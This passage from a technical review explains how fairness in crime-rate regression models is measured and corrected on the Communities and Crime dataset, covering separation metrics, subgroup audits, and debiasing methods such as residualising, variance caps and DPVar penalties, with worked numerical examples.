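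Here the model overstates crime more severely in group B and understates it equally in both. Each average covers only the communities with that type of error, so these measures don't show how common the errors are. A group with one overestimate of 100 gets the same score as a group with fifty overestimates of 100. Heidari and colleagues also reversed the crime scale so that higher values meant less crime. A positive residual in their results therefore means the model predicted too little crime.

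The difference in average squared error measures a different harm, which is that predictions are less reliable for one group. In the example, it is 25,000 − 10,000 = 15,000. *Understanding and Mitigating Accuracy Disparity in Regression* (Chi, Tian and colleagues, 2021) calls its absolute value the error gap and tests ways to reduce it on several datasets, including Communities and Crime. Heidari and colleagues object that this measure treats helpful and harmful errors alike. If the prediction for B1 were 200 too low instead of 200 too high, the squared error would be the same.

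A model can also close this gap by becoming less accurate for group A. Agarwal and colleagues offer an alternative, bounded group loss, which sets a maximum error for every group. With a limit of 20,000, group A passes and group B fails, and making worse predictions for A wouldn't make B pass.

### Separation, and why it is hard to measure

Separation requires that, among communities with the same recorded crime rate, predictions not depend on the group. A1 and B1 are the only communities from different groups with the same recorded rate, and the model predicts 100 more crimes per 100,000 for B1. A police department that relied on these predictions would treat two places with equal recorded crime differently. A2 and B2 can't be tested this way because neither has a match in the other group.

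When outcomes are yes or no, an auditor can count the predictions for each outcome and group. A crime rate can take so many values that few communities share exactly the same one. Even in the normalised file, where the recorded rate has only 101 possible values, a protected group of 219 communities averages about two per value. Pooling similar rates into ranges puts more communities in each comparison, but the result then depends on how wide the ranges are.

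Steinberg and colleagues avoid matching by testing whether a prediction helps to guess a community's group once its recorded rate is known. They train one classifier, a model that estimates the probability of belonging to a group, on recorded rates alone. They train another on recorded rates and predictions together. Under separation, the predictions should add nothing. For each community they calculate

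ratio = (odds of being in B, given recorded rate and prediction) ÷ (odds of being in B, given recorded rate alone)

and average the ratios, with 1 as the ideal. Suppose the recorded rate of 400 alone suggests a 50% chance of being in group B, so the odds are 1. If the predictions change that chance to 20% for A1 and 80% for B1, the odds become 0.25 and 4. The average ratio for the two communities is about 2.1, a clear violation.

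The average can also conceal a violation, since ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 average exactly 1. Steinberg and colleagues found that models with clear disparities could look fair for this reason. Their other measure, conditional mutual information, is more robust. It averages the logarithm of

probability of the true group, given recorded rate and prediction ÷ probability of the true group, given recorded rate alone

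For both A1 and B1 this is log(0.8 ÷ 0.5) = 0.47. Dividing by the highest possible value, 0.69, gives 0.68 on a scale from 0 (separation holds) to 1. Neither measure requires access to the model, so an outside auditor can use them. Both can also detect groups whose predictions have the same average but different spreads.

Steinberg and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the Communities and Crime dataset, using a fairness penalty from Berk and colleagues. The penalty discourages different average predictions for Black communities and other communities with the same recorded crime rate. When the penalty was small, the model still predicted more violent crime in Black communities than in others with equal recorded rates. A larger penalty improved separation (the similarity of predictions across groups at the same recorded rate) by pulling all predictions towards the overall mean, which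 made them less accurate.

*FairReweighing* (Xi and Yu, 2025) audited an ordinary linear regression on the same dataset, classing communities as predominantly white or not. Over 20 random splits, the average ratio was 1.58 and the mutual information, without the final division, was 0.191. With natural logarithms, that means the predictions raised the probability assigned to a community's true group by about 21%, as a geometric average. The predictions therefore carried a good deal of racial information beyond what recorded crime explained.

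These estimates are less dependable for ranking models. In *On the Consistency of Fairness Measurement Methods for Regression Tasks*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2024) trained 22 models on Communities and Crime and scored their separation with both Steinberg and colleagues' ratio and a measure based on a different kind of correlation. The two rankings correlated at only 0.64, so one method sometimes showed an improvement where the other showed a decline.

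The choice of classifier also affects audit results. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad (2025) replaced the usual logistic regression with two more flexible versions. On Communities and Crime, the new separation rankings correlated with the original at 0.12 and −0.07. Another comparison in the same study gives 0.69 instead of −0.07, so the degree of instability is uncertain.

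Part of the problem is that odds rise steeply as a probability approaches 1. A probability of 0.999 means odds of 999, while 0.9999 means odds of 9,999. In one test of independence, the version of the ratio that ignores recorded crime, 112 communities had probabilities above 0.999 and the score was 79.78. Capping the probabilities at 0.99 reduced the score to 8.19, and capping them at 0.9 reduced it to 0.94, close to the ideal of 1, even though the crime predictions stayed the same. An auditor should therefore report several measures and plot predictions against recorded rates for each group, a check that Steinberg and colleagues recommend.

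Another approach compares pairs of communities. *Comparative Separation* (2026) shows how to evaluate separation using judgments about which of two cases ranks higher, instead of exact outcomes. It also describes earlier work that converts numerical outcomes into such pairs. But rankings discard the size of errors. In the four-community example, the model correctly orders every pair with different recorded rates, so a test of ordering alone would find no disparity.

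### Why the measures conflict

Every prediction equals the recorded rate plus the error, so for any model

difference in average prediction = difference in average recorded rate + difference in average error

In the example, 250 = 200 + 50. If the groups' average recorded rates differ, a model cannot equalise both average predictions and average errors. Xi and Yu prefer separation to parity partly because even a perfect model fails parity when the groups' recorded rates differ.

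The table compares the original model with three alternatives. The last two rows show the most accurate predictions that someone who already knew all four recorded rates could make under each kind of parity. Differences are B minus A, except at thresholds, where they are absolute values.

| Predictions for A1, A2; B1, B2 | Average prediction | Largest gap at a threshold | Prediction at a recorded rate of 400 | Average error | Average squared error | Squared error, all four |
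|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 500, 700; 600, 1,100 | 250 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 15,000 | 17,500 |
| Perfect: 400, 800; 400, 1,200 | 200 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal averages: 500, 900; 300, 1,100 | 0 | 50% | −200 | −200 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Full parity: 400, 1,000; 400, 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 0 | 20,000 |

Equalising the averages makes separation worse, because B1 now gets a prediction 200 below A1's. Full parity removes that difference but doubles the average squared error, and it overstates crime in group A by 100 while understating it in group B by 100. Chi and colleagues proved that some loss is unavoidable. If two groups have identical distributions of predictions but different distributions of recorded rates, their average squared errors must add up to at least

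½ × (distance between the distributions of recorded rates)²

The distance here is 200, the average difference after pairing the lowest rates with each other and the highest with each other. The theorem therefore gives a minimum of 20,000. The real minimum in the example is 40,000, so the theorem proves that the minimum is above zero but understates it.

Separation also conflicts with sufficiency, the condition that communities with the same prediction have the same distribution of recorded rates in both groups. Suppose a model satisfies sufficiency and explains 60% of the variance within each group. If the relationships are linear, its average prediction for communities with a given recorded rate lies 60% of the way from their group's mean to that rate. The group means are 600 and 800, so for a recorded rate of 400 the average predictions are

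- Group A: 600 − 0.6 × 200 = 480
- Group B: 800 − 0.6 × 400 = 560

The gap of 80 is the unexplained 40% of the difference between the group means. Steinberg and colleagues found that separation and sufficiency conflicted in the Communities and Crime data. With a small penalty, their model nearly satisfied sufficiency but violated separation. Increasing the penalty improved separation but caused the model to violate sufficiency.

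Despite these conflicts, some disparities can be avoided with little loss of accuracy. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) searched for linear regressions whose training error on Communities and Crime was within 1%, 5% or 10% of the minimum. Some had smaller gaps in average prediction between majority-white and majority non-white communities than the minimum-error model, with similar accuracy on new data.

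### Patrols, services and prices

The right measure depends on what a high prediction leads to. If it leads to patrols that residents experience as a burden, overestimates do the most harm, so separation and the positive residual difference are the natural measures. Semsar and colleagues measure the patrols themselves, comparing the average share of police that each group's neighbourhoods receive and the ratio of a neighbourhood's police share to its crime share.

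Suppose the four communities have equal populations and a department assigns officers in proportion to predicted crime. The average B community gets 29% of the officers and the average A community gets 21%. The average police-to-crime ratio is 1.17 for group B and 1.03 for group A, so group B is more heavily policed even relative to its recorded crime.

If a high prediction brings money for victim services or youth programmes, underestimates are the harmful errors. The negative residual difference is zero in the example. The overestimate for B1 would bring it extra funding, so an audit would be wrong to count this error as harm to B1.

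Predictions could also affect prices. Suppose an insurer charged $10 more for every 100 predicted crimes. Customers in group B would pay $25 more on average, $20 because of higher recorded crime and $5 because of the model's errors. Someone who accepts prices based on recorded crime would object only to the $5 and would measure the disparity by the difference in average error. The difference in average prediction reflects the full $25, so it suits someone who thinks residents shouldn't pay more for living in a disadvantaged place.

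Heidari and colleagues argue that every fairness measure contains a moral assumption. They say separation assumes that cases with the same recorded outcome deserve the same treatment, while parity assumes that everyone deserves it. Separation's assumption is doubtful for towns, because a resident has little control over the local crime rate.

### Sampling error in small groups

A measured gap may be due to chance, especially when the protected group is small. Xi and Yu's ordinary regression explained 63% of the variance in crime. If that also held for unnormalised rates, the typical error would be about 375. With 66 protected communities out of 599, roughly the mix in Du and colleagues' test set, the margin of error for the difference in average error would be

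1.96 × √(375² ÷ 66 + 375² ÷ 533) = 96

An audit of that size could not distinguish the example's gap of 50 from zero. With 23 protected communities out of 199, as in one of Berk and colleagues' ten parts, the margin would be about 163. Averaging over many random splits makes a result depend less on any one split, but it adds no new communities to the data.

Small groups also make disparities look larger than they are when an audit reports only the size of a gap. Even if the model's average error did not really differ between groups, the absolute gap in the test with 66 protected communities would average about 39. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) found the same upward bias in common summaries of disparities across many groups. It warns that the usual remedy, dropping small groups from the analysis, can further marginalise the people in them. In the case studies from *On (assessing)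 the fairness of risk score models* (2023), results for small groups were often too uncertain to support any claim of unfairness.

The margins above assume that errors in different communities are independent, which is doubtful for neighbouring places. *NORA* (2026) compares seven crime models on census tracts in Atlanta. It concludes that low overall error doesn't guarantee fairness to small groups, and that errors must also not cluster geographically. If a small group lives in a few adjacent tracts, errors there are likely to point in the same direction rather than cancel out. The comparison covers only one year of crime, and the paper acknowledges that seven models give it little statistical power.

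In large samples, even a modest racial gap can be statistically significant, so significance alone does not establish that the gap is large enough to matter. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025), which tested predictions about individual people, not communities, found a racial gap of 4.2 percentage points in one error rate. That gap was 33 times its standard error.

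The recidivism study also used a stricter significance level because it ran two tests. The same precaution applies to an audit that tries several measures. If an audit ran seven independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. The measures overlap, so the chance is probably lower, but an auditor who picks the worst result afterwards will still report false disparities too often.

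## Audits of subgroups defined by many racial shares and incomes at once

An audit that compares two groups of communities at a time can miss unfairness towards places that combine several characteristics. Suppose a model labels towns as high-crime or low-crime, and an auditor examines 400 towns with low recorded crime. The table shows how many the model wrongly labels high-crime. Each of the four inner figures is out of 100 towns.

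| | Low Black income | High Black income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High Hispanic share | 30 | 10 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Low Hispanic share | 10 | 30 | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Total | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |

The false-positive rate is the percentage of low-crime towns that the model labels high-crime. It is 20% whether a town's Hispanic share is high or low, and 20% whether its Black income is high or low, so an auditor who checked each column separately would find no difference. But the rate is 30% in towns with both a high Hispanic share and a low Black income, compared with 10% in other heavily Hispanic towns.

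*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) calls this problem "fairness gerrymandering", proposes a way to find and reduce it, and tests the method on the Communities and Crime dataset.

### Which subgroups the audit covers

An imperfect model can't be fair to every conceivable subgroup. The communities it wrongly labels high-crime form a subgroup with a false-positive rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only subgroups that a simple rule can define. Their rule multiplies each protected column by a weight, adds the results, and includes a community if the total reaches a cutoff. For example, a positive weight on the Hispanic share and a negative weight on Black income would tend to select communities with a high Hispanic share and low Black income.

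Each subgroup gets a score:

unfairness = (low-crime communities in the subgroup ÷ all communities) × |subgroup's false-positive rate − overall false-positive rate|

If the 400 low-crime towns belonged to a dataset of 500, the subgroup in the example would score 100/500 × |0.30 − 0.20| = 0.02. Weighting by size keeps the audit from reacting to chance errors in a few towns, but it also lets a small subgroup fare very badly and still score low. A gap of 50 percentage points scores only 0.005 if the subgroup's low-crime towns make up 1% of the data.

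The experiment used 18 protected columns, which Kearns and colleagues describe as racial shares, incomes by race, the racial make-up of the police, and a couple of related columns such as the percentage of residents who don't speak English well. Four shares, six incomes, six police columns and two others would add up to 18. Their description of the data doesn't include how the experiment handled the police columns, which are mostly blank. If the audit used them, some of its subgroups may depend heavily on the values used to fill the gaps.

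### The game between learner and auditor

Eighteen columns define far too many subgroups to check individually. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair subgroup is essentially as hard as learning to predict the model's decisions from the protected columns. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can do this for every dataset, but ordinary regression often does it well enough on real ones.

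Their method sets two algorithms against each other. The learner fits a model that labels the 30% of communities with the most violent crime as high-crime. The auditor searches for the subgroup that the model treats most unequally. Each round has the same steps:

1. The learner fits a linear classifier to all 122 predictors, including the racial ones. In the first round it aims only for accuracy.
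2. The auditor takes the low-crime communities and runs a regression that predicts, from the 18 protected columns alone, how often the classifiers fitted so far label each one high-crime. The regression yields a rule, and the rule defines a subgroup.
3. If the subgroup's unfairness exceeds a chosen limit, the auditor adds a penalty for it. Otherwise it adds none.
4. The learner fits a new classifier that balances accuracy against the average of all penalties so far.

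The penalties change how much each mistake counts. Suppose a mistake normally counts as 1, and the average penalty on the subgroup in the example has a weight of 2. The subgroup contains a quarter of the low-crime towns. A false positive inside it now counts as 1 + 2 × 0.75 = 2.5, and one outside it counts as 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. The next classifier will therefore make fewer false positives in the subgroup and more elsewhere, which may create a new worst subgroup for the auditor to find.

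To label a town, the final model picks one of the classifiers from all rounds at random, each with equal probability. A borderline town could therefore be labeled high-crime on one run and low-crime on the next, which may be awkward for a police department that has to explain its decisions.

### What fairness cost in accuracy

Most runs had roughly settled after 8,000 rounds. Kearns and colleagues obtained a range of models by varying the limit on unfairness. The table adds a middle point from their follow-up study, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018). The table's last column shows what the score means for a subgroup whose low-crime communities make up 10% of the data.

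| Model | Share of communities mislabelled | Unfairness of worst subgroup found | Equivalent gap in false-positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.12 | 0.025 | 25 points |
| Middle | 0.16 | under 0.005 | under 5 points |
| No measured unfairness | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline: label every community low-crime | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline, a trivial rule, is perfectly fair by this measure because it never produces a false positive. The most accurate model makes 18 fewer mistakes per 100 communities than the baseline, and the model with no measured unfairness makes nine fewer, so removing all measured unfairness halves the improvement. The middle option is more attractive because it removes over four fifths of the unfairness while adding four mistakes per 100 communities, or about 80 in the whole dataset.

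All of these results are in-sample, meaning Kearns and colleagues measured error and unfairness on the same 1,994 communities they used to fit the models. They justified this by saying they wanted to know whether the algorithm works, and that mathematical guarantees cover new data if the dataset is large enough. But with 122 predictors and only about 16 communities per predictor, the classifier has probably fitted some chance patterns. Error and unfairness would likely both be higher in new communities, and the follow-up left tests on new data to future work.

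### Four datasets and a more thorough search

The follow-up study applied the method to Communities and Crime and to three datasets about individuals, which cover law students, school pupils and adults' incomes. It compared the method with a simpler one that equalises false-positive rates for each protected column separately, after splitting columns such as the racial shares at their means. On three of the four datasets, including Communities and Crime, the simpler method left much more subgroup unfairness. On the law school data, fairness on each column also produced subgroup fairness. The pattern in the invented table therefore occurs in real models, though not always.

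The auditor's regression can miss the worst subgroup, so a result of "no measured unfairness" doesn't rule out an unfair one. To check, Kearns and colleagues ran a version with two protected columns, the white and Black shares, and scored 400 subgroups directly. The worst score was 0.028 for the ordinary model and under 0.0028 after 1,301 rounds. This is good evidence that the method works with two columns. The check can't be repeated for the main experiment, which has 18 columns, because a search with the same spacing would have to score 20¹⁸ subgroups, or about 260 billion trillion.

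Kearns and colleagues report that, in the two-column test, the ordinary model surprisingly had a higher false-positive rate in communities with relatively large white shares and small Black shares. Steinberg and colleagues' lightly penalised regression was biased in the opposite direction.

The published figures also make the reported direction doubtful. The relatively white subgroups had an average score of about 0.024, while the model mislabelled about 12% of all communities. If every mistake were a false positive inside these subgroups, a score of 0.024 would require at least 0.024 ÷ 0.12 = 20% of low-crime communities to lie outside them. If only half the mistakes were false positives, at least 40% would have to lie outside, again with no false positives among them. A reversed sign seems more likely, and rerunning the test with the Algowatch Project's public code, *GerryFair*, could show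 whether the sign was reversed. The code can also audit false negatives, which matter more when a high-crime label brings a town extra services.

### Too many subgroups for 1,994 communities

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness*, also protect 18 columns, but a different set: the four racial shares, the six incomes by race, and eight columns on language and immigration, with none on the police. They turn each column into a binary attribute, such as high or low Black income, and treat every combination of the 18 attributes' values as a subgroup. They don't state the cutoffs, so readers can't reproduce the subgroups from the description.

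Eighteen yes-or-no attributes allow 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations, but only 1,180 occur in the data. These contain an average of 1.7 communities each, and all but five contain at most 19 (1% of the dataset). A false-positive rate calculated from one or two communities is almost meaningless.

Lee and colleagues deal with this by ignoring subgroups below a minimum size, which they set at 1% of the data in their main comparison. They also add larger groups so that the method doesn't neglect everyone else. Splitting the communities at each cutoff gives 36 of these groups, and splitting them at each pair of cutoffs gives up to 612 more.

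The larger groups also keep size weighting from hiding bad treatment that is spread across small subgroups. Lee and colleagues give an example with four subgroups of ten cases each. The model gives a positive label to nine cases in each of the first two subgroups and to one in each of the others. The overall rate is 50%, so every subgroup scores 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. If the first two share an attribute, they form a single group that scores 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. When a badly treated group is split into two equal subgroups, each gets half the original score, and with hundreds of tiny subgroups each score would be close to zero.

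For each community, the method records +1 or −1 for membership of each protected group and combines these values into a weighted total. It also converts the model's prediction for the community into a second number. Training then alternates between two steps. The first step adjusts the weights and the conversion so that the two numbers correlate as strongly as possible. A strong correlation means the predictions reveal which groups a community belongs to. The second step changes the model to weaken the correlation while keeping its predictions accurate.

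The method is called "doubly regressing" because it adjusts both sides of the regression. A single search covers any number of groups, and its result is always at least as large as the worst group's disparity. Reducing that result therefore lowers the upper bound on every group's disparity.

Lee and colleagues tested on communities that the model had not seen, which improves on the in-sample results. They used half the data for training, 10% for choosing settings and 40% for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. On Communities and Crime, they report a better trade-off than a method that penalises disparities on single attributes, and better single-attribute fairness than their own version of Kearns and colleagues' method. That version penalises the tiny subgroups instead of searching linear combinations, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the original. In theory,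 the original also covers single attributes, because a cutoff on one attribute is a linear rule.

These comparisons appear only as graphs. The one table for this dataset covers a different task, in which the model sorts communities into five classes and the only protected attribute is the percentage of residents who don't speak English well. The method cut the disparity from 0.108 to 0.054, but accuracy fell from 45.7% to 38.0%. An earlier method reached a disparity of 0.056 with an accuracy of 36.5%. The single attribute defines only two groups, so the table provides no evidence about subgroup fairness.

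Lee and colleagues broke down their results by subgroup size. The method consistently reduced disparities for large subgroups, but for small ones the reduction was around zero or negative and varied widely. They conclude that one can't reliably regard the small subgroups as fairly treated.

### Is a community with high Black income a protected group?

Both methods treat incomes by race as protected attributes, so towns with high Black incomes count as a group that a model could treat unfairly. Kearns and colleagues call the dataset "particularly appealing for the initial experimental evaluation" of their algorithm, mainly because it has many sensitive columns with continuous values. That is a good reason to test an algorithm on the dataset, but it doesn't show that anyone should protect these subgroups in practice.

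It is hard to find a legal basis for protecting these subgroups. According to the Greenlining Institute's *Algorithmic Bias Explained* (2021), the United States has no general law against algorithmic bias. Its discrimination laws apply in particular contexts, such as credit, housing and employment, and protect attributes such as race and gender. The average income of a town's Black residents describes the town, not any person's race, so a white resident and a Black resident of the same town would both belong to the "high Black income" group. Using this average to make decisions about people could still raise a legal problem, because someone has to sort residents by race to calculate it.

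The moral case for auditing a subgroup is also weak when income alone defines it. A town with 20 prosperous Black residents and a town with 8,000 would fall into the same subgroup, although a false high-crime label would affect far more Black people in the second town. A subgroup defined by low Black income is no better, because it would include the towns with unreliable recorded incomes of zero.

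Income is more useful for defining subgroups when it is combined with a large racial share. If a model often falsely labels towns as high-crime when many of their residents are Black and Black incomes are high, local poverty is a less plausible explanation for the errors, and the model may be relying on race itself. Residents of such towns would have a reasonable complaint. But these towns are probably rare, since few of the Black neighbourhoods in Peterson and Krivo's data had low poverty, and an audit that weights subgroups by size gives small ones little weight.

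An audit of every combination covers the important subgroups and may do little harm by itself, but enforcing its results reduces accuracy. The auditor also picks subgroups by their score, regardless of whether anyone has a reason to protect them. A learner might mislabel more towns to equalise error rates for a subgroup defined mainly by Native American income and recent immigration.

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) cites earlier criticism that fairness research uses inconsistent notions of race and relies heavily on the same datasets. Treating the income of a town's Black residents as a protected attribute is open to both objections. Starting with a few combinations that residents would recognise, and using a group's income only where the group is large enough for a reliable census figure, would make more sense for an audit meant to inform real decisions.

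## Debiasing methods that treat racial shares as continuous quantities

A debiasing method changes a model's data, training or outputs to reduce a measured disparity. Some of these methods use racial shares as the percentages the census reports, so nobody has to choose a cutoff for the Black share that puts a town in a protected group. The simplest need only ordinary regression, while the newest train a second neural network to estimate how the first network's predictions vary with demographics.

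### Two simple corrections

When an analyst deletes the Black share, poverty and similar columns absorb part of its weight. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed a way to prevent this. The analyst fits the model with the Black share included, so the other columns have no need to stand in for it. To make predictions, the analyst then gives every community the same Black share, the average for the dataset:

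predicted crime rate = constant + w₁ × (average Black share) + w₂ × (community's poverty rate) + …

Pope and Sydnor illustrated the method with data from a US programme for unemployed workers. They concluded that it can eliminate proxy effects while preserving accuracy that a ban on contentious variables would lose. The coefficient-shift test described earlier compares the first step's model with one that omits race. Huang and Hooker also suggest this test for New York's insurance rules.

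In the earlier two-predictor example, the standardised coefficients were 0.49 for the Black share and 0.27 for poverty, and the two predictors had a correlation of 0.5. Setting the Black share to its average, which is zero after standardisation, reduces the prediction to 0.27 × poverty. Two equally poor communities then get the same prediction, whatever their racial make-up. But a community whose Black share is one standard deviation higher is, on average, half a standard deviation higher in poverty, so its predicted crime rate is still 0.14 standard deviations higher.

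Residualising removes that difference too. The analyst subtracts from every other column the part that the racial shares explain, and fits the model to what remains:

residual poverty = poverty − 0.5 × (Black share)

Residual poverty gets the same weight of 0.27, so the prediction is 0.27 × poverty − 0.14 × (Black share). The prediction has no linear relation to the Black share overall, but its formula includes race again, so of two equally poor communities, the one with more Black residents gets the lower prediction.

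The table compares the approaches. Each difference is how many standard deviations the average prediction changes when the Black share is one standard deviation higher. The figures assume linear relationships.

| Model | Difference overall | At equal poverty | At equal recorded crime | Variance in crime explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both columns | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 45% |
| Black share deleted | 0.26 | 0 | 0.15 | 27% |
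| Black share held at average | 0.14 | 0 | 0.08 | 21% |
| Poverty residualised | 0 | −0.14 | −0.06 | 6% |

Holding the share at its average removes its direct effect and the extra weight that poverty would otherwise absorb, but leaves the difference in predictions that comes from Black communities being poorer. Residualising achieves mean demographic parity, but among communities with the same recorded crime rate, the model then predicts less crime where more residents are Black. It also removes most of the model's accuracy, an unusually large loss that occurs because the example has only one other predictor. *A Novel Regularization Approach to Fair ML* (2022) likewise objects that full residualising may go too far towards fairness.

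Whether the remaining 0.14 is unfair depends on whether poverty is a legitimate basis for the prediction. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, defend such differences with an invented example. In it, a customer's expected claims depend only on one characteristic, X₁. The protected attribute has a correlation of 0.1 with X₁ and 0.9 with another characteristic, X₂. A price based on X₁ seems uncontroversial, yet it violates parity, separation and sufficiency.

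Parity would not force this insurer to charge everyone the same price, although Lindholm and colleagues say it would. In their example, a price based on 0.9 × X₁ − 0.1 × X₂ is independent of the protected attribute, because the two correlations cancel. That price can reproduce 99% of the variance in the uncontroversial price, so parity would lose almost no accuracy. The remaining objection is that customers would pay partly according to X₂, which has nothing to do with their expected claims. A residualised crime model uses the Black share in the same way, to offset the other predictors' correlation with it.

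A nonlinear model requires more than inserting the average racial share. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) describes the general method, in which the analyst computes a prediction for each possible value of the protected attribute and averages the results. In a crime model, this would include predicting the crime rate of a rich suburb as if it were 80% Black. Few such communities exist, so the model would be extrapolating.

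### Capping the racial part of the predictions

Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, developed a compromise between an ordinary regression and a fully residualised one. They divide each prediction into two uncorrelated parts, one from the sensitive columns and one from the residualised columns, and cap the fraction

variance of the sensitive part ÷ variance of the whole prediction

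A cap of 0 gives the residualised model, and a cap of 1 gives ordinary regression. With one sensitive column, the capped fraction is the squared correlation between that column and the predictions. The method also accepts several sensitive columns, including numerical ones such as racial shares.

The cap makes the set of permitted weights nonconvex, so a standard algorithm can stop at a poor solution. Komiyama and colleagues proved that an easier problem has the same optimum, so ordinary software can find the most accurate model that meets the cap.

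*Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) offered a simpler method. It penalises large weights on the sensitive columns and raises the penalty until the model meets the cap. The weights on the residualised columns never change, so the software only has to search for the size of the penalty. The same idea works for other models, such as those with yes-or-no outcomes.

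The two methods can give quite different models for the same cap, as the two-predictor example shows. "Difference" again means the overall difference in average prediction.

| Cap | Komiyama: weight on residual poverty | Komiyama: difference | Komiyama: variance explained | Ridge: difference | Ridge: variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0 | 6% | 0 | 6% |
| 5% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 14% | 0.05 | 12% |
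| 20% | 0.51 | 0.22 | 24% | 0.12 | 19% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.43 | 38% | 0.24 | 30% |
| None | 0.27 | 0.63 | 45% | 0.63 | 45% |

The ridge version always gives residual poverty a weight of 0.27. Komiyama and colleagues' method meets the cap partly by increasing that weight, which makes the prediction more variable and the racial part a smaller fraction of it. Their method is more accurate at a given cap but allows a larger racial difference. The ridge version is better for limiting the difference itself. If both methods allowed a difference of 0.43, the ridge version would explain 41% of the variance in crime and theirs would explain 38%.

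Scutari and colleagues compared the two methods on Communities and Crime, with the Black share and the foreign-born share as the sensitive columns and 101 other predictors. They tried seven caps from 0 to 0.5 and repeated ten-fold cross-validation 50 times. The ridge version had slightly smaller prediction errors, but Scutari and colleagues called the difference negligible in practice. Both methods met the active caps on held-out communities. An older method by Zafar and colleagues, which limits the covariance between predictions and each sensitive column, did much worse at a cap of zero, where it predicted the same crime rate for every community.

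In their comparison, Scutari and colleagues also corrected an error in the experiments by Komiyama and colleagues, who had residualised the columns with a penalised regression, which leaves some correlation with the sensitive columns. In a simulation by Scutari and colleagues, this error distorted the capped fraction by 3–5% at the strictest caps and by up to 16% at a cap of 0.10. Their corrected results still largely agreed with the original ones.

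These results are now mostly of historical interest, partly because the comparison used only 810 communities. The copy of the data in fairml has 1,969. According to its documentation, this copy omits a column of community codes with many missing values, so the earlier analysis may have lost more than half its rows because of gaps in a column with no predictive use.

The choice of sensitive columns is a bigger limitation, because the white, Asian and Hispanic shares and the incomes by race remained ordinary predictors. A model with a cap of zero could therefore still predict more crime where more residents were Hispanic, as long as its predictions were uncorrelated with both the Black and foreign-born shares.

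The cap is still in use. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) extends it to models with very many predictors and uses an estimate of the sensitive attribute.

### Penalties that detect nonlinear dependence

Agarwal and colleagues point out that methods like that of Komiyama and colleagues enforce only a limited form of independence, such as a lack of correlation. Suppose a third of towns are 0% Black, a third 10% and a third 20%, and a model predicts crime rates of 900, 500 and 900 per 100,000 for the three groups, respectively. The correlation between the Black share and the predictions is zero, even though the predictions depend on the share.

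Maximal correlation detects this because it is the highest correlation that any pair of transformations of the two quantities can produce. If the analyst replaces the Black share with its distance from 10%, its correlation with the predictions rises from 0 to 1. Maximal correlation is zero only if the predictions and the share are independent.

Kernel penalties compare pairs of communities using kernels, which are formulas that score how similar two communities are. The penalty, usually the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), uses one kernel for demographics and another for predictions, and it is large when demographically similar communities also tend to have similar predictions. A linear kernel detects only linear dependence, while a more flexible one can detect the pattern in the three groups of towns. Flexible kernels need a score for every pair, which means about four million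 scores for Communities and Crime, a manageable number, but over four billion for a dataset of 67,000 records.

Both kinds of penalty can push a model towards full distributional parity, which is stricter than equal averages and can cost more accuracy.

### Equalising averages across ten demographic columns

*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, by Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, targets the averages alone. Its measure, DPVar, starts from the average prediction for communities with a given demographic profile, such as a particular combination of racial and age shares:

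DPVar = variance, across profiles, of the average prediction for each profile

For the three groups of towns, the averages of 900, 500 and 900 give a DPVar of about 35,600, the square of 189. In the linear two-predictor example, DPVar is the square of the overall difference. It falls from 0.40 with both columns to 0.07 after deletion, 0.02 with the Black share held at its average, and 0 after residualising. DPVar is zero exactly when mean demographic parity holds.

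DPVar compares averages, so it can be zero even when the extremes are unequal. Petrulionyte and colleagues warn that a low DPVar doesn't mean a model is fair overall.

Their method minimises

average squared error + (penalty weight) × DPVar

The difficulty is that DPVar depends on averages that nobody can calculate directly. With ten continuous demographic columns, hardly any two communities have the same profile, and the averages change whenever the model does. Petrulionyte and colleagues therefore use two neural networks. One predicts crime without seeing the demographic columns, and the other estimates the average prediction for each profile. Training alternates between two steps:

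1. **Inner optimisation.** The second network learns to estimate the first network's current predictions from the demographic profile alone. Least-squares regression estimates averages, so its output approximates the average prediction for each profile.
2. **Outer optimisation.** The first network adjusts to reduce its squared error and to bring the profile averages closer together. The second network then needs updating, and the cycle repeats.

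Petrulionyte and colleagues tested two versions of the outer step. Functional bilevel optimisation (FBO) uses a formula for how the penalty should change the predictions. The push on a community's prediction is proportional to

penalty weight × (average prediction for its profile − overall average)

If communities with a certain profile have high predictions on average, FBO lowers all their predictions, including any that are already low. The other version, iterative differentiation (ITD), runs a few more training steps of the second network and traces how a change in the first network would affect those steps, which takes more time and memory.

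Unlike the method of Komiyama and colleagues, both versions use demographics only in training, so a finished model can make predictions for a town without data on its racial make-up.

### The test on Communities and Crime

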